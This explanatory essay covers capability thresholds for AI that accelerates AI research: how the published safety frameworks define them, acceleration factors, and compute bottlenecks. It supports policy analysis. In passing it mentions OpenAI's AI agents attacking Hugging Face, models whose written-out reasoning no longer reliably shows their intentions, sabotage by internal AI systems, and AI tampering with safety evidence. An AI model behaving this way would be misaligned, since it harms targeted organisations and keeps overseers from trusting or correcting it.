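# Setting thresholds for AI capabilities whose harm is speeding up other harms

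## What is a capability whose harm is speeding up other harms?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, most of which are obviously dangerous. For example, a model might help someone with ordinary scientific training make and spread a pathogen. Evaluators can trace the steps from the model's answers to people falling ill, and check whether a beginner gets further with the model than without it. An ability like this is a *direct-harm capability*, meaning that someone can use it to cause the harm itself.

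By contrast, a model that doubles the speed of AI research doesn't harm anyone directly. Any harm comes from the models that follow, which arrive in one year instead of two, perhaps before anyone has worked out how to guard against them. One of those later models may be the one that helps with the pathogen. The ability to speed up AI research is an *accelerating capability*, meaning that its main danger is that it makes other dangers arrive sooner. The leading example is *automated AI research*, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Its end point, at which an AI system designs and trains its own successor with little human help, is called recursive self-improvement.

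### Safety frameworks and the if-then rule

A *safety framework* is a policy in which an AI developer states in advance which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model acquires one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published one. These frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*, which are described levels of ability. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer must either put stronger safeguards in place before going further or halt. People can agree on such a rule even if they disagree about when, or whether, a model will reach the threshold.

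OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a fairly clear example in its High threshold for biology. A model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse ready before release. The next threshold, Critical, covers new kinds of danger, and OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches it until the company has specified good enough safeguards.

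The rule was tested in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI found early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating because, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and build ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI then released the model under stronger safeguards.

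The "then" half of the rule is less binding than it sounds, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. A threshold in that policy is therefore partly a trigger for action and partly a public statement of what ought to happen.

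### Deployment starts inside the company

"Deployment" suggests a product launch. That is about right for the pathogen case, since the people to worry about are mostly outside the company. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment.

When the capability is AI research, the users who matter most are the developer's own staff. According to company figures reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) for every workday of human labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase was more than 80% as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.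 A developer can use a model this way without ever selling it, so a rule that applies only at launch would come too late for most of the speed-up.

The frameworks now partly address this. Google extends its safeguards for AI-research capabilities to "high-risk internal deployments", but exempts further development of the model. OpenAI goes further at the Critical level and requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring. Even so, safeguards on individual models may be the wrong way to address the pace of development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a roadmap of 19 October, said it thinks policies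 against dangerous deployment may need to be paired with one on how fast development proceeds.

A more awkward difference from the pathogen case is that developers want automated AI research. No AI company is trying to build a model that helps terrorists, and if a model turns out to have that ability, the company can train it to refuse and add filters. But OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* includes building an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals, and Kahn reports a target date of March 2028. Refusals and filters make little sense for an ability the company is trying to create. The remaining options are to protect the model from theft, monitor what it does, and control how fast the work goes.

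### Why developers treat the speed-up as dangerous

Faster research is not obviously bad, and the three companies give different reasons for worrying about it.

Google calls these abilities a "cross-cutting risk factor" because they can contribute to several kinds of harm at once: misuse by people, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and structural risks, which come from how AI changes society rather than from any one actor. Google writes that, if managed badly, these abilities may "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". It is also concerned about theft, since someone who steals a model that is good at AI research can use it to build stronger ones.

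OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks could emerge too fast for its current oversight to identify and contain them. These risks include losing control of the AI system itself. This concern is less hypothetical now than when OpenAI wrote about it in 2025. Kahn describes a September 2026 essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that researchers can rely less and less on reading a model's written-out reasoning to check its intentions, which has been one of their main tools.

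Anthropic argues that AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats in its policy, including chemical and biological weapons, "develop very quickly".

Anthropic's reason depends on the other threats being real, because speeding up something harmless does no harm. OpenAI's would still apply even if nobody had yet identified the threat, since the problem is that the overseers no longer know what they are overseeing. Either reason might call for a separate threshold, or only for watching the existing ones more closely.

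All three share the premise that protection will speed up less than danger does. If safeguards sped up by the same proportion, the same events would happen sooner, but society would be about as well prepared for each one as before. Pachocki relies on something like this possibility when he argues that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is the need to build defences with them. Kahn finds the argument circular, and it does assume that the defences get built first. Anthropic's experience offers a small piece of evidence for the premise, since human review became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code. Laws and elections will not speed up much either. The premise therefore looks reasonable for any protection that depends on people checking or agreeing to things, but much less certain for protection that AI can supply, such as finding and patching software flaws.

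### The class is wider than AI research

The definition includes research in fields other than AI. Anthropic's threshold, for example, covers systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large top-tier research teams in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples include energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

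Some of these examples are closer to direct harm than others. A model that speeds up a weapons laboratory is close to being a direct-harm capability. One that speeds up energy research is much further off, and its danger lies in what a sudden advantage might lead states to do. The line between direct harm and acceleration is also blurred in biology, where OpenAI defines its whole category as the ability to "accelerate and expand access to" research. The useful test is where most of the danger comes from. When a model helps a novice with a known pathogen, most of the danger comes from the help itself.

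For now, Anthropic tests only for acceleration of AI research, on the grounds that this field probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than the others. These practical reasons do not show that accelerating robotics or weapons research is safe, and a model could in principle transform one of those fields while no published test measured it. Anthropic's partial answer is that faster AI research would tend to speed up the other fields too, so monitoring it covers some of the risk from them.

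### Why such a threshold is hard to set

OpenAI says that it tracks a capability as dangerous only if evaluators can measure it, but in the same document it describes the risk of speeding up other harms as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration".

To begin with, the harm has no size until someone specifies what is going faster. Anthropic in 2026 shows how much hangs on the choice:

| What went faster at Anthropic | Reported factor |
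|---|---|
| A small AI training program, after Claude rewrote it for speed | about 52 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 |
| Staff members' own estimate of their output, compared with having no AI | about 4 |
| Overall progress in AI capabilities, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 |

The first three figures are Anthropic's, and it warns that the 52 is no guide to real training runs, the 8 measures quantity rather than quality, and the 4 is probably too high. The last is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Only METR's estimate concerns the speedup that brings other dangers closer. Each figure is smaller than the one before partly because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole, which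 computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI cuts that half to nothing, the project finishes only twice as fast.

An evaluator can ask a model questions about pathogens and grade the answers, but can't measure a doubling of research speed this way. Research speed depends on what hundreds of people do with the model, how much computing power they have, and whether the company reorganises its work. Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". OpenAI's spending figures support this. In August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A gap that wide within one company is hard to attribute to the model.

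The company therefore holds the evidence and decides what outsiders can see. METR's staff had extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way. A company that is moving faster may also have hired more people or bought more chips, so there is a problem of *attribution*, or working out how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

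Timing is the last difficulty, and perhaps the worst. A change in the rate of progress can be seen only after it has lasted a while, and by then the developer is already using the models responsible. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, the evaluators judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed their early warning threshold. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, so the delay of almost four months may have done no harm on this occasion. Five days later, according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic declared its threshold for accelerated research met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. This approach avoids the delay but makes the decision depend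 on a prediction.

Evaluators have four kinds of evidence. *Uplift studies* are experiments that compare people working with an AI system to people working without it. Measures of task length estimate the longest job, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Anthropic reports that this figure for its own models rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later, although Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The record of progress, often in the form of a *capability index* that combines many benchmarks into one score, can show whether new models are improving faster than old ones did. Forecasts cover what has not happened yet. For example, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in Axios' *Behind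 the Curtain* (2026), gave odds of more than 60% that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

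## What exactly is being sped up, and compared with what?

A threshold for the speed of research needs an *acceleration factor*, the rate of progress with AI help divided by a stated *baseline* rate, so that 2 means twice as fast. Whoever sets the threshold must therefore choose which kind of progress to measure and which baseline to compare it with, and either choice can turn a large speed-up into almost none.

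### Five quantities with one name

Suppose an AI agent takes one hour to fix a software fault that would have taken an engineer ten. That task is now done ten times faster. The engineer's productivity, meaning all the useful work they do in a week, has risen by much less, because they also spend time in meetings, reading and waiting for results. The laboratory's research output is all the research the organisation completes, and it depends on computing power for experiments as well as on people. Algorithmic progress is the rate at which methods for building AI improve. Researchers often measure it by how much the computing power needed to reach the same ability falls each year. Overall AI progress also includes the effect of bigger computers. A common measure of it is *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency.

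Productivity causes the most confusion because people use the word in several senses. The AI safety group Redwood Research separated some of them in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, after Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from the model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research considers how much faster everyone would have to work without AI to be as useful as they are with it. Other possible measures are how many times more staff the company would need and how long last week's work would have taken without AI. The results can differ widely, because having everyone work four times as fast is worth much more than having four times the staff, and last week's work may include jobs that nobody would have bothered to do without AI.

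The share of work that AI does is not a speed-up in any of these senses. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish this share from the effect on AI progress and propose separate measures for each.

### From one task to overall progress

Suppose that AI makes 60% of a researcher's work ten times faster and leaves the rest alone. Amdahl's law gives the gain in productivity. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of k, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

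1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here the factor is 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Work done without AI now takes up 87% of the researcher's time, so even an infinitely fast AI could only raise the factor to 2.5.

The remaining steps need assumptions, because nobody has good measurements of them. Let algorithmic progress rise as productivity to the power 0.4. An exponent below 1 allows for two kinds of loss. The laboratory has no more computing power than before, so its research output rises by less than its researchers' productivity. Some of the extra research also repeats what colleagues have already done, so algorithms improve by less than output rises. If the exponents for these losses are 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.4, each of the five quantities gets a number:

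| Quantity | Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time on one task | 10 | Assumed |
| A researcher's productivity | 2.17 | AI speeds up 60% of the work |
| The laboratory's research output | 1.47 | Productivity to the power 0.5 (assumed) |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.36 | Research output to the power 0.8 (assumed) |
| Overall AI progress | 1.18 | Algorithms supply half of progress (assumed) |

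The company could truthfully announce either the 10 or the 1.18.

Making the AI even faster at the same tasks would hardly help. At 100 times the speed instead of ten, productivity would still be below 2.5 times its original level. If the tenfold speed-up covered 80% of the work instead of 60%, productivity would rise to about 3.6 times that level. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds its economic model around this difference. Efficiency gains produce more AI research work per unit of computing power, while capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only humans can do.

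Amdahl's law can underestimate the gain, though, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, when they actually do more of whatever has become faster. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half of their time, Amdahl's law would cap the productivity gain at a factor of 2. Kwa assumes that extra code is worth something even if the other work stays the same, and gets 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.8. This result barely changes across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work, but it depends on the new code being as valuable as the old. It may be less valuable, because AI may write more lines to do the same job and people now build tools that they would never have written by hand. Allowing for this, Kwa settles on about 2.5, and notes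 that others at METR disagree.

Redwood Research has published a similar chain of estimates, using an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.4 and assuming that algorithms supply two thirds of progress. If Anthropic's staff really did work four times as fast, algorithmic progress would be about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times. But Redwood also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those, the same fourfold gain gives an overall factor of about 1.3 or 2.1, so the choice of exponent determines whether the estimate stays well under a threshold of 2 or crosses it.

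### Working backwards from a threshold

Anthropic's threshold applies to overall progress, and a footnote in its policy explains what doubling the rate of progress would mean. In the footnote's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

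If computing power still grows threefold, because AI researchers can't speed up chip factories, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year. So AI would have to triple algorithmic progress to double overall progress.

The general formula follows from treating overall progress as a weighted average. Call the overall factor m, and let s be the share of baseline progress that comes from algorithms. In the footnote s is one half, because algorithms and computing power each contribute a factor of 3. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must go faster by a factor of

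1 + (m − 1)/s

For m = 2 and s = ½, this gives 3. For m = 5 it gives 9, so in the footnote's example algorithms become almost 20,000 times as efficient in a year.

Nobody knows precisely what share of overall progress, s, comes from better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold to tenfold a year, and reports that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year. Those figures put s between about 0.4 and 0.6. Doubling overall progress would then require algorithmic progress to be between 2.6 and 3.5 times as fast. The formula assumes that better algorithms and bigger computers contribute independently. They probably don't, because the paper cites evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic gains have been larger in bigger models.

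Thresholds that look different can be equivalent. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) proposes treating an AI as very dangerous if it could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. A laboratory that used to halve the computing power it needed every twelve months would then halve it every four, an eightfold reduction in a year. If algorithms supply half of AI progress, tripling the speed of software progress doubles the speed of progress overall, so Davidson's factor of 3 is equivalent to Anthropic's factor of 2.

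The requirement becomes much steeper when expressed as productivity. With the exponent of 0.4 from the worked example, tripling algorithmic progress takes researchers who are almost 16 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to take over at least 94% of their work, even if it did its part instantly. Published estimates of the productivity needed for a doubling also vary widely:

| Source | Productivity factor needed | What doubles |
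|---|---|---|
| Kwa | about 3.5 | Research and development, leaving out larger training runs |
| Redwood Research | about 5.3 | Overall AI progress |
| Anthropic | roughly 40 | Overall AI progress |

Kwa and Redwood use the same exponent, and their answers differ only because Kwa stops one step earlier in the chain. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on tests of the model, Anthropic estimates that doubling the speed of progress would take about ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported, or about 40-fold. Redwood is very sceptical and thinks a 40-fold gain would much more than double the speed of progress. But if algorithms supply half of progress, as in the footnote, Anthropic's figure fits an exponent of about 0.3, the lowest that Redwood finds somewhat plausible. The disagreement could therefore be about how much research depends on computing power.

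Overall progress is an average over many abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may speed up progress first on tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, and much less on messier ones. An overall factor of 2 could then combine a factor of 4 in some abilities with almost no change in others. Success at hacking seems easier to check than success at running a laboratory, so a single overall factor might give too little warning of some dangers and too much of others.

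### Is research short of people or of computing power?

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which take computing power. If they already have more good ideas than they can test, a million automated researchers will mostly add more untested ideas. But if careful thought can replace some of the experiments, the extra researchers will help a lot.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. A value of 0 means that one input cannot replace the other, as with left and right shoes. Below 1, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one eventually limits output however much there is of the other. Above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other.

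Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the figure for AI research. They used data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw computing power, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which grow more expensive as models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On that estimate, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

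The data don't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate from the research group Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but that is close to the reverse of what Whitfill and Wu assumed. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

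Sceptics of a large speed-up have therefore used estimates from other industries. Epoch AI pointed to US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, at this elasticity, unlimited brilliant researchers with fixed computing power could improve algorithms at most about six times as fast as today. Other estimates from the wider economy put the ceiling anywhere from 2 to 100 times today's pace.

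Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the true ceiling is higher. Its best argument is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so more experiments can be run on the same hardware. Forethought also points out that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the previous decade, even though training runs grew faster than the supply of chips and the world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest models. This counts against the objection that only experiments of that size matter. Forethought adds that the manufacturing figures measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones, and come from much smaller changes than the ones at issue. It considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and expects one above 30, though this rests more on judgement and conversations with researchers than on data. Even so,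 it gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year.

If algorithms supply half of progress, doubling the overall rate requires algorithmic progress to triple, which even the manufacturing ceiling of six allows. For a threshold of 2, then, the dispute mainly affects how much research labour is needed. In the model Forethought uses, with equal weight on labour and computing power, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour if the elasticity is 1, about 12 times if it is 0.83 (the bottom of Forethought's preferred range) and more than 20 times if it is 0.7. A threshold of 5 requires algorithmic progress to be nine times as fast, which a ceiling of six would rule out unless computing power also grew faster.

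People who do the research seem to see merit in both positions. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a human. The researchers expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to limit the gains from this 900-fold increase in labour, but they also expected that the copies could learn much more from each experiment. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* reverses the thought experiment and describes a company with the usual computing power but far fewer researchers and far less time. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress has some reason to expect a company with more and faster researchers to make more, although the two cases may not be exactly symmetrical.

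### How far do extra researchers duplicate each other?

Doubling a laboratory's staff may not double its useful discoveries, because researchers may make the same discovery twice and the second adds nothing. A factory, by contrast, can make twice as many washing machines with twice the staff and machines. Most economic models account for duplicated research with a fixed penalty, like the exponent of 0.8 in the worked example, so that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion.

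*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this can't hold for very large numbers. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, imagines a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has similar limits. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and a million automated researchers would need plans that don't overlap and a way to combine their results.

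At any given time, a laboratory can use only so many researchers productively. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise that limit. If the tools improve as fast as the number of automated researchers grows, the standard models are right. If they improve more slowly, progress still speeds up but takes longer to do so. If they improve too slowly, automation raises the rate of progress once, and the rate doesn't keep rising.

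Automated researchers have some advantages here, because new copies start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and results. But they also share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Nobody knows how these effects balance, because economists have barely studied the question. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. That experiment looks feasible and would measure one of the least certain numbers in the chain.

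The same losses affect whether a speed-up keeps growing by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research effort by at least 15%. They get only about 9% a point, even when they take the fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic at face value and spread it over the 16 points that models had gained since early 2025. They stress that the 9% figure is very rough and probably rising.

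### Compared with what?

Suppose a laboratory made ten units of progress in its first year, without AI. Two years later the easy discoveries are gone, and the same staff would make only five units a year without AI. But AI doubles their output, so they make ten again. The acceleration factor is 10/10, or 1, compared with the laboratory's first year, and 10/5, or 2, compared with what the staff would now achieve without AI.

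AI may already be helping to maintain the pace of AI research without increasing it. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its use of recent models has been a key factor in maintaining its current rate of progress, with no clear signs yet of dramatic acceleration beyond that rate. This would not surprise economists, because companies in industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady pace. IFP, a US policy think tank, considers it possible that even full automation of AI research would only continue the current trend. In that case, a laboratory with no human researchers could have an acceleration factor of 1 compared with its own past rate of progress.

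The observed past is the better baseline for judging whether dangers are arriving faster than institutions are used to. If the pace hasn't changed, nobody has lost any time to prepare. It's also the only baseline anyone can measure. But the choice of years matters a lot. If AI help already made research 1.3 times as fast during the baseline period, doubling that pace means going 2.6 times as fast as without AI. A baseline that moves forward each year is even worse, because it can miss a gradual speedup. A laboratory that speeds up by 30% every year never doubles its previous year's pace, but after three years it is going 2.2 times as fast as when it started.

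The no-AI baseline better shows how much the laboratory depends on AI, and so how quickly the pace might change. In the example, AI supplies half of the progress while the overall rate looks flat. If the models improve faster than the problems get harder, the pace will rise, and a comparison with the past will show this only afterwards. But nobody can observe the world without AI help. A company that lost its models would hire more people and choose different projects, so estimating how its present staff would manage alone probably overstates what AI contributes. Anthropic's policy requires a doubling relative to both an expected rate and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without significant AI help, which guards against a false alarm but makes the threshold harder to reach.

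## Where do the published frameworks draw the line?

The wording of a company's threshold matters a lot because the size of a speed-up depends on what goes faster and what it is compared with. The current published texts are version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's (April 2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's (2026). Each company checks whether AI progress has accelerated and whether AI could do its researchers' jobs. For the second check, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use a *substitution test*, which is whether a model could replace a developer's human researchers at comparable cost.

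### How Anthropic's threshold changed

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research ability to its policy. It feared that rapid advances could outpace its capacity to evaluate them, and it thought that a model's skill at AI research might give early warning that AI could soon automate research in other fields.

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy split the threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher level if it could cause dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", meaning the growth of effective compute. The acceleration would count as dramatic if effective compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that average at about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth came to roughly 1,000-fold. The example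 in the current policy starts from ninefold growth a year, so doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth in a year. Both figures represent a doubling of the rate of progress, but the one in version 2.1 is about twelve times as large.

The lower level soon became hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded in its policy changelog that its newest model had not reached that level, but added that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. For a model at that level, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing the main risks from misaligned goals and how it had dealt with them. It had already decided not to rely on its own judgement about whether a model needed such a document, and had promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether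 or not the model reached that level.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. The current text has a separate threshold for sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The test for AI research in version 3.0 was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

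Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement. It described the change as minor, but the two readings differ greatly. Under the assumptions of the worked example in the previous section, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by only about 16%. Anthropic's staff have estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive, so the company might already have crossed its threshold under the productivity reading.

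### Replacing the whole research staff

Under version 3.4, a company can reach the threshold in either of two ways. Anthropic considers one of them met if its models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of 5. If the research staff cost $1 million a day, a system that did all their work for $5 million a day would still count. Allowing the higher cost makes sense if AI keeps getting cheaper to run, because a replacement that is too expensive today could be cheap a year later.

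The policy sets a much stricter requirement for how much of the work AI must do. A model that could do 95% of it would not qualify, even though Amdahl's law would let the remaining people get the work done up to 20 times as fast. In the worked example, a gain of about 16 times was enough to double overall progress. If those assumptions are roughly right, Anthropic will reach its threshold because progress has doubled, before AI can replace the last researcher.

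One advantage of the substitution test is that Anthropic can apply it before any speed-up happens. This makes it a *leading indicator*, whereas a faster trend in capabilities is a *lagging indicator*, visible only once the speed-up has happened. The test also doesn't require estimating how much progress comes from algorithms and how much from computing power. But researchers do many things that nobody has written down, such as deciding which project to abandon, and it is hard to show that a model could do all of them unless researchers actually hand them over to it.

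### Doubling the rate of progress

The other way to reach the threshold is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate described in the previous section. The fastest sustained rate in that baseline must have lasted for at least three generations of models, so a single unusually good release can't set that rate. The doubled rate has no similar minimum duration.

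Anthropic must also find it plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Finally, it must seem likely that the acceleration would become even greater if the trend continued.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but is giving a personal opinion.

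"Plausible" is a low standard for attribution, and probably the right one, because a company that waited for proof that AI had caused the speed-up could wait for years. But Anthropic's wording is inconsistent. The sentence that introduces this test refers to acceleration for reasons that "likely relate" to automation. If the company's researchers thought there was a 30% chance that AI explained most of a doubling, that would arguably satisfy "plausible" but not "likely", and under the policy the company decides which word applies.

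Because of the words "or expect", Anthropic does not have to wait for a faster trend to show up in its data, but it does not specify how far ahead it may look or how confident it must be. Two careful people with the same data could reach different verdicts if one looks six months ahead and the other two years.

### Why a steady pace doesn't count

A laboratory can rely on AI for half of its progress while its overall pace stays constant, as in the previous section's example. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company does not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools.

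Anthropic argues that in such a case there could be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. Something other than AI is slowing research, AI is offsetting the slowdown, and the two could continue to cancel out. The company wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and a steady pace is not a sign of that.

This is reasonable as long as the two forces keep cancelling out, but they might not. If a shortage of chips was holding research back, a few new data centres could end the shortage, and the company would suddenly get the full benefit of the AI help it already had. A steady pace is also weak evidence that people still understand and control the work. The substitution test covers part of this gap, because a laboratory that could replace its whole research staff with AI would meet the threshold even if its progress had not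 sped up. But a laboratory where AI did 90% of the research at the old pace would meet neither test.

In the same note, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning hard to turn into something it can measure. It revised the wording twice in the five months after version 3.0. Both edits ruled out readings that would have made the threshold easier to reach, but neither kept Anthropic from declaring it met in November. A sceptic could still object that a company shouldn't edit its own threshold while its models are approaching it, especially to make it harder to reach. The edits were public, though, and under the policy the board must approve such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

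### What Anthropic does at the threshold

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.1 required the ASL-3 security standard and the written case about misalignment at the lower level for AI research. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for its packages of safeguards.) At the higher level, it required at least the next security standard, which was meant to stop states from stealing a model.

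The current policy instead sets out company plans and industry recommendations side by side. Anthropic plans to:

- run ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models;
- assess its models systematically for misalignment, partly by studying their internal workings;
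- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders whom it pays to look for them;
- publish reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

These plans don't depend on reaching the threshold. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met its goal for finding weaknesses on 6 October, about a month before it declared the threshold met. The goal covered only the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic tested its automated system against outsiders' findings on the biological-weapons filters. This work is useful, but it would have happened anyway, so it can hardly count as a consequence of crossing the threshold.

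The recommendations for the industry are far more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them unilaterally. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute. Level 4 means withstanding most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive. It should show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

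A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable" under the policy, which creates some firm duties. If Anthropic removes so much from the model's published risk report that readers can't judge its conclusions, it must give an almost complete version to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

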